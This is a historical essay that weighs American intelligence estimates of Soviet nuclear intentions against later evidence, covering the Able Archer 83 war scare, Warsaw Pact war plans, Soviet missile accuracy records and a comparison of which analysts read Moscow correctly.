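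American forces added to the tension in the spring of 1983, when navy aircraft in a large Pacific exercise made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island. Andropov then ordered his forces to shoot down any further intruders. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course.

### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 2 to 11 November, according to a British report. In the scenario, fighting between the superpowers' allies in the Middle East led to a Soviet invasion of West Germany, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear weapons.

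The exercise had some new features that year. NATO had changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the exercise began with forces already at general alert, but this time the staff sent messages that moved imaginary forces up through each alert stage, starting from normal readiness. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The exercise also came at the end of a larger series, Autumn Forge, in which the United States flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

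The Soviet reaction was unusual. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and from 4 to 10 November the air forces suspended all other flights, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. American intelligence reported that helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for the US Air Force in Europe, told his commander there was too little evidence to justify raising the alert level of American forces. The alert level did not change, and the exercise ended on schedule.

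### The estimate of 1984 and the report of 1990

In the spring of 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Fritz Ermarth, by then the intelligence officer responsible for the Soviet Union, wrote the estimate. His best argument was that the Soviet Union had raised the readiness of only selected air units. A government that thought NATO might attack would have alerted far more of its forces.

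The argument depends on American intelligence having seen the whole alert. Colonel General Viktor Yesin, who served in the headquarters of the Strategic Rocket Forces, later said some of the force's missiles had also gone on heightened alert and that Marshal Ogarkov, the Chief of the General Staff, was in the main protected command post at the climax of the exercise. But he said he and his colleagues knew NATO was holding an exercise, although they couldn't entirely rule out a strike.

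A week after Able Archer, Reagan wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them it did not intend to attack. In June 1984 the CIA's director sent him a memorandum that listed Soviet preparations for war and took Soviet fears more seriously. Reagan called the events "really scary".

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in February 1990, after Perroots complained when he retired that the agencies had not examined it properly. Its 94-page report drew on more than 75 interviews and American intelligence files. The Board found that the Soviet leadership had been "genuinely worried" and that some Soviet forces had been preparing to preempt or counterattack. It said the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without meaning to, and it criticised the 1984 estimate as overconfident.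 It thought the agencies had assumed that because Americans knew the United States would not start a war, Soviet leaders knew it too.

This is what Team B had called mirror-imaging. The Board had complained in 1975 that the estimates understated Soviet strength, and now it complained that they understated Soviet fear. Its second case was stronger because it had evidence of what Soviet forces had done. But it was still inferring what leaders thought from those actions, and an alert during an enemy exercise can be a routine precaution.

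### The sceptical case and the missing pages

Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, argued that the best evidence of Soviet bloc fears had to come from the bloc itself. The East German defence minister briefed his country's leader on Able Archer without alarm. An East German military report described the scenario accurately and said it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak military intelligence report covered the exercise in little more than a page. A Soviet general said the armed forces had listened to NATO's nuclear release communications and expected to recognise a real order. RYAN's technology still needed much work in 1986, and even Gordievsky later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

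Miles also argued that Soviet leaders had manufactured much of the public fear to stop the American missile deployment. He quoted Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, foreign policy aide to Brezhnev and Andropov, as saying "we scared our own people."

This is strong evidence against the idea that the world came within minutes of nuclear war, but weaker evidence that nobody in Moscow was afraid. East German and Czechoslovak officers would not have decided whether to launch Soviet missiles, and Moscow may not have told them everything. Retired officers may also have forgotten, or been asked about the exercise by a name they didn't know. Marshal Akhromeev did not remember "Able Archer" in 1990, but he did remember Autumn Forge as one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. He said he had felt no immediate threat of war in 1983, though he had thought the United States might start one some day. He also dismissed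 Gordievsky's story as self-serving, telling Hines that the General Staff would not have shared such secrets with a KGB officer.

Soviet material not meant for foreigners, including Andropov's speeches to the KGB, points to some real fear. In February 1984 *Military Thought* told officers that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack, although it attributed part of this judgement to Western observers. The evidence as a whole suggests a lasting fear of American intentions, strongest in Andropov and the KGB, and a cautious alert in November 1983. There is no good evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack that week. The National Security Archive, which has long argued that the scare was real, found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

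Some of the American evidence has become harder to find. In February 2021 the State Department published Perroots's retirement memorandum in a volume of its official history of American foreign policy. The volume disappeared from the Department's website in 2022, according to The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, and returned in January 2025 without 15 pages about Able Archer. The Washington Post reported the deletion in November 2025. The Department said that courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memorandum, but the National Security Archive (2025) pointed out that the appeals court had not addressed removing text already in print.

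The deleted pages contained evidence for both sides. Perroots wrote that a Soviet air army had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, and two senior CIA officials called the episode "worrisome". But the pages also included a 1988 recollection by Robert McFarlane, Reagan's National Security Advisor during the episode, that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and that Washington should ignore them in either case. Reagan's diary suggests that he was more sympathetic.

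### What the misreadings cost

John Hines, who compared American assessments with the later testimony of Soviet officials, concluded that the misreadings had done little to drive the arms race but could have been dangerous in an extreme crisis. He gave two main reasons why they had little effect on the arms race. Soviet arms factories and design bureaus kept producing missiles largely to keep themselves busy, so American restraint would not have reduced the numbers much. And even an accurate American estimate would have shown that a secretive and hostile state had a huge arsenal, which was reason enough to respond.

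This is convincing about the number of Soviet missiles but less so about the rest of the arms race. Hines himself found that exaggerated estimates had helped to spur American procurement, and he thought PD-59 might have been unnecessary. Almost all his Soviet sources told him that new Soviet weapons were mainly reactions to American ones, including multiple warheads, better accuracy and cruise missiles. So American programmes based partly on a misreading could have affected which weapons the Soviet Union built, even if they didn't affect how many.

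Misreading Soviet intentions also drew attention away from Moscow's conventional forces. In the early 1980s Hines and his colleagues in defence intelligence concluded that Moscow was improving these forces so that it could fight in Europe without nuclear weapons. They spent hours explaining this to NATO's supreme commander, who used their analysis to argue for stronger conventional defences. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked to hear it, Hines recalls, intelligence managers who believed that Moscow was committed to fighting a nuclear war cut the briefing to 12 minutes and removed its substance. Hines was an aggrieved participant, so his account needs some caution, but it is plausible, because officials who expected Moscow to use nuclear weapons almost casually had little reason to ask why it was spending so much to avoid using them.

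The second part of his judgement is harder to test, because the superpowers avoided another crisis as serious as Cuba's after 1962. Hines thought that Soviet leaders were so reluctant to use nuclear weapons that Washington had far more room for error than it realised. If he was right, even a bad misreading might have done no harm.

Able Archer is the closest test of his warning, and gives it some support. Perroots later asked what might have happened if American forces had gone on alert in response to the Soviet alert. The CIA officials who answered him accepted that another officer might have recommended this, and that it could have led to serious escalation. KGB officers would have had good reason to tell the government, which Andropov was running from a hospital bed, that a higher alert was preparation for an attack, because their instructions for RYAN described the American alert levels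 in detail.

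## What war plans, weapons records and Kremlin papers show

Since 1989 retired Soviet officials have described their nuclear planning to John Hines and other American researchers. Documents written during the Cold War have an advantage over these recollections, because nobody produced them to explain Soviet policy to Americans afterwards. Historians have gained access to Warsaw Pact war plans and exercise papers in eastern Europe, lecture notes from the Soviet General Staff's academy, and the papers of a Party official who dealt with missiles. These documents confirm that the Pact's officers planned to fight a huge nuclear war in Europe. They also indicate that the Soviet missiles that worried Washington most were much less accurate than it thought. They contain very little about what Soviet leaders thought would be left after a war.

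### The Czechoslovak plan of 1964

In *Planning for Nuclear War*, Luňák published a war plan he had found in the Prague military archives in February 2000. It is dated 11 October 1964, three days before Khrushchev's fall. In wartime the Czechoslovak army was to form a "front", a group of armies under Soviet command, and attack through southern Germany into France. It was to reach a line through Bayreuth, Regensburg and Passau by the end of the first day, be across the Rhine and near Besançon by the seventh or eighth, and then head for Lyon. The press release *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe Published* (2000), from the Parallel History Project historians who first put the plan online, gave nine days for reaching Lyon.

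The front was to use 131 nuclear weapons (96 missiles and 35 bombs). It would use 41 in its opening strike, 29 to complete its first task and 49 during the rest of the advance, and keep 12 in reserve. Most of the targets were American and West German troops, headquarters, air defences and nuclear weapons.

The planners assumed that NATO would start the war with surprise nuclear strikes on Czechoslovakia's political and economic centres, airfields and troops. Even so, they assumed their own side would have roughly as many divisions, tanks, guns and aircraft as NATO throughout the advance. They also planned to rebuild railways and lay a fuel pipeline as far as Karlsruhe. By the end of the operation, the front's hospitals were to have beds for only 18 percent of the casualties who needed them. The plan includes no estimate of civilian deaths.

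Václav Vitanovský, the Czechoslovak chief of operations, recalled that his staff wrote the plan from Soviet directives and took it to Moscow for approval. The Parallel History Project attributed it to the Soviet General Staff. Either way, the plan reflects Soviet thinking. However, Soviet leaders soon doubted that the Czechoslovaks could carry it out and gave them less territory to take.

Luňák concluded that Soviet strategists saw a massive nuclear strike as preparation for a traditional victory, won by occupying the enemy's land. His conclusion supports Richard Pipes's claim that the officers took fighting a nuclear war seriously. But it is poor evidence that anyone expected a victory worth having, because the planners did not work out what NATO's opening strike would do to the country they were defending.

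### Exercises from East Germany to the Rhine

The East German files are more extensive. Boll (1994), in *By Blood, Not Ballots*, drew on research in about 25,000 surviving files and interviews with former officers. He described attacks along five routes through West Germany, with a possible sixth through Austria and Switzerland. The East German defence minister told colleagues that the aim was to reach the Bay of Biscay on the thirtieth day and the Spanish border on the thirty-fifth. In a 1980 exercise, the organisers gave the attacking forces about 320 nuclear missiles and bombs.

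East Germany also prepared to occupy West Berlin. By 1980 it had printed 4.9 billion marks of occupation currency, and in 1985 it made 8,000 bravery medals. Officials listed about 170 places to seize, including the sewage works in one district, and had filled in the names of many future administrators.

The money printed for the capture of West Berlin is the best evidence in the files that anyone expected a victory of some kind. But West Berlin lay inside East Germany and had only 12,000 NATO soldiers to defend it, so the Warsaw Pact could probably have taken it in almost any war. Printing the money cost little, and it does not show that anyone in Moscow thought a nuclear exchange with the United States would end well.

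Heuser (1993), in *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s*, also concluded from Pact and East German archives that Pact exercises had long rehearsed an offensive meant to reach the Channel within days. NATO's exercises, by contrast, usually ended with an armistice on the old border.

The Polish evidence includes a map from a 1979 Warsaw Pact exercise called Seven Days to the River Rhine, which the government released in 2005. The Independent's *Soviet plans to annihilate Europe revealed* described red mushroom clouds over Brussels, Antwerp, Munich and Stuttgart, and blue ones over Warsaw and a strip of Poland. NATO would have struck that strip to stop Soviet reinforcements moving west, and Polish officers thought about two million Poles would have died. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, Pact forces aimed to reach the French border within a week of a NATO attack. The Polish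 defence minister, Radosław Sikorski, released the map partly to discredit Poland's former communists, so he had a reason to stress how aggressive it looked. The head of the military archive said NATO plans shown to Polish officers in Washington were "a mirror image" of it.

A second Polish document, the Wilson Center's *Operational Directive from a Military Exercise* (1979), begins with a conventional NATO attack on East Germany and the Baltic. The Pact's forces first defend East Germany, then advance along the north German coast, land on Danish islands and disrupt oil platforms in the North Sea.

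| Date | Plan or exercise | How the war begins | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Czechoslovak war plan | NATO nuclear strike | Near Besançon by day 8, then Lyon |
| June 1979 | Directive in Polish files | NATO conventional attack | The Dutch and French borders |
| 1979 | Seven Days to the River Rhine | NATO nuclear strike | The Rhine in a week |
| 1983 | Soyuz-83 | NATO aggression | Denmark, West Germany, the Low Countries and France by days 35 to 40 |

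Hungary's national archives hold some minutes of the Pact's top political committee. In the Czechoslovak plan, the Hungarian army and the Soviet troops beside it had the modest task of guarding Hungary's borders.

### First strike or preemption

Some readers of these papers saw a plan to use nuclear weapons first, without waiting for any sign of a NATO attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Combing the Cold War Archives*, the German defence official Hans Rühle and his son Michael, a NATO official, found a plan for a massive surprise first strike on Western Europe in the Czech documents. Boll argued that Pact forces would have had permission to use nuclear weapons from the start of an offensive.

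They had reasons to distrust the scenarios. A Pact officer could hardly have written that his own side started the war, so a scenario that begins with a NATO attack proves little. That attack also did suspiciously little harm to the Pact armies that were supposed to advance on France immediately afterwards. East Germany kept 70 to 80 percent of its soldiers in barracks at all times, and six of its divisions could be fully ready within a day.

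The wording of the 1964 plan added to the confusion. Its "first nuclear strike" means the first of the front's own salvos. The troops were to advance "immediately after the nuclear strike", but the plan does not specify whose strike.

John Hines and his colleagues thought that readers of the East German files had mistaken preemption for a first strike. In the National Security Archive's summary of their argument, Pact planners assumed that NATO would be the first to prepare to use nuclear weapons, and that the Pact would see the preparations and try to fire before NATO did. Luňák found accounts from the 1960s that three sources had to confirm NATO's preparations before a massive strike.

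Preemption fits the documents better. The CIA (1978) described the usual scenario as a period of rising tension, a NATO attack and a few days of conventional fighting, though it knew of at least one exercise in which Soviet forces attacked first, in response to a NATO build-up. In a March 1975 scenario from the Wilson Center (1975), the "Westerners" attack with conventional weapons, lose, retreat up to 70 kilometres into West Germany and turn to nuclear weapons two days after the war begins. The scenario was a fair reading of NATO's real policy. A Soviet commander who expected NATO to turn to nuclear weapons would have had a strong reason to strike just before it did.

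The arrangements for warheads also suggest that the plan did not assume a surprise attack by either side. In 1964 Czechoslovakia had no nuclear warheads on its territory, and the Soviet Union was to deliver them in an emergency. A surprise NATO strike would have caught the Czechoslovak missile units without warheads, so the plan made sense only if a crisis gave Moscow time to send them.

Secret speeches suggest that the fear of NATO was sincere. Heuser (2016), in *Military Exercises and the Dangers of Misunderstandings*, quoted Marshal Ogarkov telling the Pact's chiefs of staff in September 1982 that the situation was comparable only with the 1930s and that the United States had, figuratively, already declared war. In January 1983 Marshal Kulikov, the Pact's commander, told defence ministers that NATO could attack under cover of its annual exercises, with practically no major preparations.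 East German spies had obtained NATO's war plans. According to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*, Eastern leaders took these essentially defensive plans as cover for a first strike.

Preemption was risky because it depended on reading the enemy's preparations correctly, and Kulikov was telling ministers that there might be hardly any to detect. But the United States had this option too. According to the National Security Archive, the American war plan of the mid-1960s provided for launching on "unequivocal strategic warning" of an attack by the Soviet Union or China.

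The papers also allow a rough test of Brezhnev's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because a staff that believed it should have changed its exercises. IDA, an American defence research institute, found that by 1982 the large exercises on both sides were almost entirely conventional, with nuclear missions moved to less visible events. Boll reported that Pact exercises appeared to leave out nuclear operations in the mid-1980s, but that nuclear operations dominated again from 1988. A staff exercise in 1989 simulated the use of 76 nuclear weapons on the West German region of Schleswig-Holstein. In May 1987 Streletz (1987), in *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker*, had told the East German leader that the Pact's new doctrine ruled out ever using nuclear weapons first. Practising nuclear war after that was compatible with the promise if NATO fired first in the scenario.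 But the shift towards conventional exercises began too early and ended too soon to be good evidence that the promise had changed Soviet planning.

### What the academy taught

Ghulam Dastagir Wardak, an Afghan lieutenant colonel, studied at the Voroshilov Academy of the General Staff in Moscow from 1973 to 1975. He secretly copied the lectures, though the academy locked away the texts at the end of each day, because he wanted Afghanistan to be able to train its own officers and depend less on Soviet advisers. After the communist coup of 1978 he went to prison three times, later fought against the government, and eventually brought his notes to the United States. *The Voroshilov Lectures* (Wardak 1989) contains the strategy lectures almost complete, with an introduction by Raymond Garthoff.

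The lectures were meant for senior Soviet officers and carefully screened foreigners, so they were not propaganda for Western readers. They cover combat readiness, deployment, large operations on land and in the air, and the relation of strategy to politics. One section describes how "the aggressor" might start a war and how Soviet forces would then enter it. The teachers, like the exercise planners, assumed that the other side would begin the war.

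That makes the course a good guide to how Soviet officers expected to fight. But its lecturers had no need to ask whether the result would be worth having, which limits the course as evidence in the same way as the journal *Military Thought*.

### Kataev's missile papers

The European papers deal mainly with troops and shorter-range weapons, while the American dispute was largely about intercontinental missiles. The best documents on those missiles come from Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Central Committee's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. He kept official papers and his own notes, which are now at the Hoover Institution in California. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, used them in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* to check American intelligence assessments.

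| | American estimate | Soviet record |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (CEP) of the first MIRVed ICBMs, mid-1970s | 470 metres, later about 400 | 650 to 700 metres |
| Accuracy of the improved versions, from 1979 | 220 to 280 metres | 350 to 430 metres |
| Strength of missile silos | 5,000 psi or more | 1,500 psi at most |
| ICBM warheads in the 1980s | About 10,000 by 1988 | A planned 6,200 to 6,500 |

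Here "psi" (pounds per square inch) measures the blast pressure a silo could withstand. After Team B challenged the agencies' accuracy estimate, they had changed it from 470 metres to about 400, which was further from the truth.

A simple formula shows why these differences mattered:

chance that one warhead destroys a silo = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

R is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo. Podvig assumes that American silos fail at 1,500 psi, which makes R about 325 metres for a half-megaton warhead. Suppose the Soviet Union aimed two such warheads at each of 1,000 Minuteman silos, 85 percent of the warheads worked, and the first explosion did not disable the second warhead.

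| CEP | Silos destroyed | Silos surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 250 metres (American estimate, improved missiles) | 830 | 170 |
| 370 metres (Soviet record, improved SS-18) | 580 | 420 |
| 700 metres (Soviet record, first SS-18) | 220 | 780 |

The American figure for missile accuracy implies that a Soviet attack would destroy nearly all the Minuteman missiles. In 1978 the agencies had projected that by 1988 only about 17 silo-based missiles would survive an attack using 2,000 warheads. If the Soviet figure is used instead, hundreds would survive such an attack and could be fired back, and the United States would also have its submarines and bombers. The Soviet Union decided to develop missiles with an accuracy of 220 metres only in 1983 and did not deploy them until 1988.

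Podvig concluded that the Soviet Union could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman force. This is slightly too strong, because by his own calculation Soviet missiles in 1991 were only just able to destroy about three-quarters of the silos, a capability that American intelligence had reported ten years earlier. Still, the threat did not exist when the Committee on the Present Danger was warning about it.

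The Soviet missiles were also more vulnerable than Washington thought. In 1979, 41 percent of the silos could withstand no more than 150 psi of blast pressure. About 300 ICBMs could have survived an American first strike and retaliated, some 40 percent fewer than the American estimate. That number fell as American missiles improved.

### What the missiles were for

Podvig argued that the papers show the programme's purpose as well as its limits. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet officers, designers and politicians fought over whether to keep the many vulnerable missiles of the 1960s, which would have been of little use unless fired first, or to build missiles that could survive an attack. Insiders called the dispute the "small civil war". The leadership chose hardened silos and multiple warheads, so that more warheads would survive for retaliation.

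Later work followed this decision. Engineers designed the new missiles to launch within about three minutes of a nuclear attack on their silos. Nuclear tests from 1977 to 1979 exposed weak electronic components, and replacing them was slow and expensive, partly because the radiation-resistant parts performed worse. The Soviet Union also built mobile missiles, warning satellites and a command system that could send launch orders during an attack. In 1980 it shelved a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy. It revived the project in 1984 but never deployed the warhead.

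The shelved warhead is better evidence than the hardened silos that Moscow was not planning a first strike. A government planning one would also want its remaining missiles to survive, but it would have been very reluctant to give up accuracy. Podvig's case has a weak point, because he wrote both that accuracy was a main goal of the improved missiles and that it was not a high priority. Soviet planners plainly wanted better accuracy, and some of the shortfall may have come from the limits of their engineering. The papers are strong evidence against the claim that Moscow had a war-winning force around 1980, but weaker evidence on whether some officers wanted one.

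### The part played by the arms industry

Much of the Soviet build-up reflected the interests of the arms industry, though Team B had treated its size as a sign of what the leaders wanted. Two rival design bureaus had developed three multiple-warhead missiles between them, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, and the government deployed all three. According to Podvig, it did so largely to satisfy the bureaus and to save money on converting silos.

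Former officials told Hines's team that this was normal. According to the National Security Archive, they described an "internal arms race" in which the bureaus produced different missiles for the same missions. The industry delivered more weapons than the armed services had requested and some they did not want. When someone proposed making fewer missiles, managers objected that workers would lose their jobs. The managers dominated the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised weapons production, and Brezhnev was too ill after 1976 to restrain them. General Makhmut Gareev thought the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy" when Dmitri Ustinov, who had run the industry, became defence minister in 1976.

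Hines concluded that industrialists had more say than the General Staff over which weapons the Soviet Union built, and especially over how many. If so, Americans who counted missiles to work out Soviet strategists' plans were partly measuring the industrialists' bargaining power.

Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored Hines's study, was not entirely persuaded that the industry determined the size of the force. His doubt has some basis. According to Podvig, planners kept to the same total of 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads through the 1980s while they replaced one missile project with another. Factories free to build whatever they liked would probably have exceeded that total. The industry's influence explains the duplication of missiles better than the number of warheads. Officers who complained about the industry in the 1990s were also shifting blame for a ruinous arms race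 onto others.

### Did Soviet leaders trust the stalemate?

Many political scientists hold that once both sides can retaliate after any attack, further competition is pointless. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a discussion of Brendan Rittenhouse Green's book *The Revolution that Failed*, opens with the difficulty of explaining why, if they are right, both superpowers kept competing so hard in the 1970s.

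Green and Austin Long argued in a 2017 article, "The MAD Who Wasn't There", that Soviet leaders did not regard mutual assured destruction as permanent. The leaders feared that better American technology could eventually threaten their ability to retaliate, and they believed that such a shift would matter politically as well as militarily. *Variable MADness* explains that mutual vulnerability depends both on the nature of nuclear weapons and on there being two states powerful enough to match each other's efforts. A government that doubted it could keep up would therefore have reason to doubt that the stalemate would last.

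Kataev's papers fit this argument rather well. Soviet planners knew that many of their silos were weak, and their prospects after an American first strike were getting worse. Redesigning guidance systems with inferior components so that they could withstand radiation is also an odd way to keep factories busy. Fear of losing the ability to retaliate explains the redesign better than the inertia that Podvig emphasised.

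The arms control record gives some further support. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that Washington used the idea of "strategic stability" in the START negotiations to tip the nuclear balance in its favour, and that the 1991 treaty embodied the American version of that idea. If so, Soviet officials who thought the balance could still move had some basis for that view.

Green and Long's argument partly supports Pipes. He was right that Moscow did not accept mutual vulnerability as permanent and that it cared about relative strength. But fearing that the United States might escape retaliation is very different from expecting to escape it oneself. That fear could lead Soviet leaders to build shelters and mobile missiles and to plan for preemption, even if they did not believe they could win. The argument also qualifies Garthoff's view, because Soviet leaders could accept that nuclear war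 would be suicidal under present conditions while worrying that it might not always be suicidal for both sides.

### What remains closed

The Russian military archives are still mostly closed to historians. No Soviet plan for a nuclear war with the United States has emerged, so outsiders can't check its targets, the order of its strikes, or how it treated preemption. The Czechoslovak plan covers only one front in Europe. Kataev's papers come from the side of government that built the missiles and contain little about the orders for using them. Even his accuracy figures come from test flights of about 6,300 kilometres, while American missile bases were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres away.

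The documents also do not show who would have decided to use nuclear weapons. Boll found no record of how the Pact would have authorised their use and could only assume that the Soviet Party leader would have made the basic decision. The accounts that describe three confirming sources do not explain what would have counted as confirmation, or what would have happened if the sources disagreed. It is unclear whether the General Staff rewrote its operational plans after the promise of June 1982.

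The largest gap in the evidence concerns the question that divided Pipes and Garthoff. Historians know about the Defence Ministry's 1968 study mainly from former officials' descriptions. It found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. No available record shows the Politburo discussing the study, comparing likely Soviet losses with anything it hoped to gain, or deciding what would count as victory.

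## Who read Moscow correctly, and why others did not

None of the main American schools was right about everything. Team B was right that Moscow wanted superiority but wrong that Moscow wanted it because it believed it could win a nuclear war. The State Department's intelligence bureau and Raymond Garthoff made roughly the opposite mistake. The table scores their claims, and those of two defence secretaries, James Schlesinger (1973–75) and Harold Brown (1977–81), against the interviews and documents that became available after 1989. Most of the American positions come from Hines, who compared them with the testimony of former Soviet officials. A dash means he recorded no distinct position.

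| Claim | Later evidence | Team B | NIEs | State Department's dissent | Garthoff | Brown and Schlesinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire for war | No | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Expectation of victory | No, though some hoped to survive | Wrong | Undecided | Right | Right | Brown right, Schlesinger unsure |
| Pursuit of superiority | Yes, mainly in numbers | Right but overstated | Half right | Wrong | Wrong | Brown wrong, Schlesinger right |
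| Acceptance of mutual vulnerability | As a fact, but not as desirable or permanent | Half right | Right | – | Half right | Brown right |
| Preemption | Preferred in the 1960s, a fallback by about 1980 | Half right | – | – | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| Cause of the build-up | Arms industry, plus fear of falling behind | Half right | Half right | Half right | Half right | Half right |

### Scoring the claims

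Nobody in the table thought that Soviet leaders wanted a nuclear war. Even Richard Pipes, in a 1986 television interview (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), said the Soviet government sought global hegemony by many means, of which military force was only one.

The later evidence on victory favours Garthoff and the State Department. A Defence Ministry study of 1968 found that the Soviet Union could not win even by striking first. According to testimony that Hines collected, Brezhnev's hand shook when he had to press a mock launch button in a 1972 exercise. The best opposing evidence comes from General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the Chief of the General Staff on doctrine. He told Hines that survival remained an accepted possibility until the early 1980s, and that after 1972 Soviet modellers used assumptions that understated the damage. Some officers may therefore have thought the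 country could survive a war in some form, though this is far from expecting to gain by one. The National Security Archive later published Hines's interviews, and Danilevich's account makes its editors' summary of Soviet views on survival, that "no one in the leadership believed it", a little too strong.

The December 1976 estimate reported that Soviet doctrine held nuclear war to be winnable, but it did not settle the agencies' disagreement about what the leaders believed. This was honest but gave little help to an official who had to act on it. Schlesinger also did not know whether Soviet leaders believed their own "pep talk".

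Garthoff and the State Department's bureau were wrong about superiority. Garthoff wrote that the political leadership had given up seeking it, and the bureau thought Moscow mainly wanted to avoid falling behind. Danilevich said the Soviet Union had sought superiority "just as the U.S." did. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled nuclear war for the General Staff, said the leadership set out to get ahead once it had reached parity in the early 1970s, and officially adopted the idea of parity only after 1985. If so, Brezhnev's public denials were at best half true. Team B still overstated the case when it wrote of "the maximum possible measure" of superiority, because spending on new weapons was almost flat from 1976.

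Team B was also wrong to take Moscow's pursuit of superiority, which was real, as a sign that it expected to win a war. Danilevich's remarks suggested to Hines that Soviet leaders sought superiority because they believed one side was always pulling ahead in the arms race, so a government that stopped at equality would soon be behind. Leaders who believed this would try to get ahead whether or not they thought the weapons could win a war.

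Brown gave the best account of mutual vulnerability. He thought Soviet leaders accepted mutual deterrence but never stopped trying to limit the damage they would suffer. Garthoff was right that they accepted mutual deterrence, but he believed they considered the balance basically stable, while Hines's sources considered it unstable. By their estimate, better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. Team B was right that Moscow rejected vulnerability as a principle, but it described nuclear weapons mainly as tools of coercion and missed how much of the Soviet effort went into ensuring the ability to retaliate.

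It is harder to judge who was right about preemption because Soviet policy changed. In the 1960s Soviet officers relied on striking first if an American attack seemed imminent. From 1969 the leadership moved towards retaliation and launch under attack, and according to Danilevich it had renounced preemption by 1980, though some officers never quite gave it up. Team B's view that Moscow would be ready to strike first if war looked imminent described Soviet policy well in 1966 but was becoming out of date by 1976. Schlesinger thought preemption a remote possibility, and Brown thought the politicians might refuse to preempt even if doctrine called for it. Both were closer to the truth, but the National Security Archive editors point out that an American government that dismissed preemption might have taken steps in a crisis that provoked it.

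A preference for striking first did not require a belief in victory. Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, attended the meeting where researchers presented the 1968 study, and he still preferred to strike first afterwards. Hines's explanation is that a commander who expects a catastrophe may want the enemy to suffer it.

Each side was partly right about the cause of the build-up. Garthoff, the State Department and Brown stressed American weapons, which help to explain which technologies Soviet designers pursued but not how many missiles the factories produced. Team B was right to look for causes inside the Soviet Union, but it looked to strategy, while Hines's sources mainly blamed the arms industry. Hines wrote that virtually every American observer underestimated the industrialists. That is slightly unfair to the sceptics Benjamin Lambeth had described in 1978, who attributed much of the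 arsenal to bureaucratic politics and momentum. Hines also conceded that analysts could not reasonably have known how far the industrialists had come to dominate the General Staff.

### Why the officials did well, and how far to trust their score

Hines found that senior officials had generally understood Moscow better than the specialists who wrote for them, and credited this to common sense. Brown, Schlesinger and Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's National Security Advisor, had doubts about the analysis they received. They looked at some of the data themselves and listened to the few Soviet specialists whose judgement they trusted.

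The comparison favors Schlesinger and Brown, however. Team B's views were written down in 1976, while theirs come from interviews with Hines in the autumn of 1991, when Soviet officers were already talking to American researchers, and people tend to remember their past opinions as better than they were. In August 1980, while still in office, Brown said that at least some Soviet circles seemed to take the theoretical possibility of victory seriously. In 1991 he told Hines that the Soviet civilian leadership had not believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. Both statements could be true, but the later one is more clear-cut.

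The officials also disagreed among themselves, so a column that combines them will usually contain one right answer. Brown thought Moscow accepted parity, while Schlesinger and Brzezinski did not. Brown judged Soviet beliefs well but still insisted that the United States threaten the Soviet leadership's command posts, which gave Moscow a reason to fear a first strike.

### What Team B's defenders and critics concluded

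Pipes's *Team B* (1986), published in *Commentary* ten years after the exercise, is the fullest defence of the panel. He repeated his complaint that American scientists had assumed Moscow would come to share their view of nuclear weapons, and added that intelligence analysts had picked up the assumption from American universities. He argued that analysts need a view of an adversary's motives, just as a knife bought by a chef means something different from one bought by the leader of a street gang.

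This is a good argument for studying motives, but it doesn't show what Moscow's motives were. Pipes was more confident about them in 1986 than the panel had been ten years earlier. The panel had hedged its sentence about winning with the word "seems", but Pipes wrote that it had found "beyond reasonable doubt" that Soviet leaders rejected mutual assured destruction and thought nuclear weapons, properly used, "promised victory". The report was still classified, so most of his readers could not compare the two versions.

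Pipes also cited Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who helped create the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Sakharov warned in 1975 that missiles with several independently aimed warheads would make a preemptive strike "strategically advantageous, and relatively safe". But he was writing as a critic of the agreement that permitted these missiles, and he said the advantage would apply to "either side". His warning is evidence that an informed Russian feared such a strike, but we can learn little from it about whether Brezhnev was tempted by one.

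The new Soviet missiles were Pipes's other main evidence. He argued that their accuracy and the weight they could carry "could have no other conceivable mission" than to destroy the American deterrent. Soviet records have since shown that when he and the panel were giving this warning, the missiles were too inaccurate to do that.

Pipes had a stronger case when he complained that almost nobody had asked whether the panel was right. Newspapers and senators had argued about its motives, he wrote, and ignored the most important question: "was the Soviet Union really seeking nuclear superiority?" It turned out that it was. But by treating superiority as the panel's principal conclusion, Pipes was defending its best claim. Team B had become famous for the claim that the Soviet Union thought it could win a nuclear war, which Pipes had also put in the title of his 1977 article.

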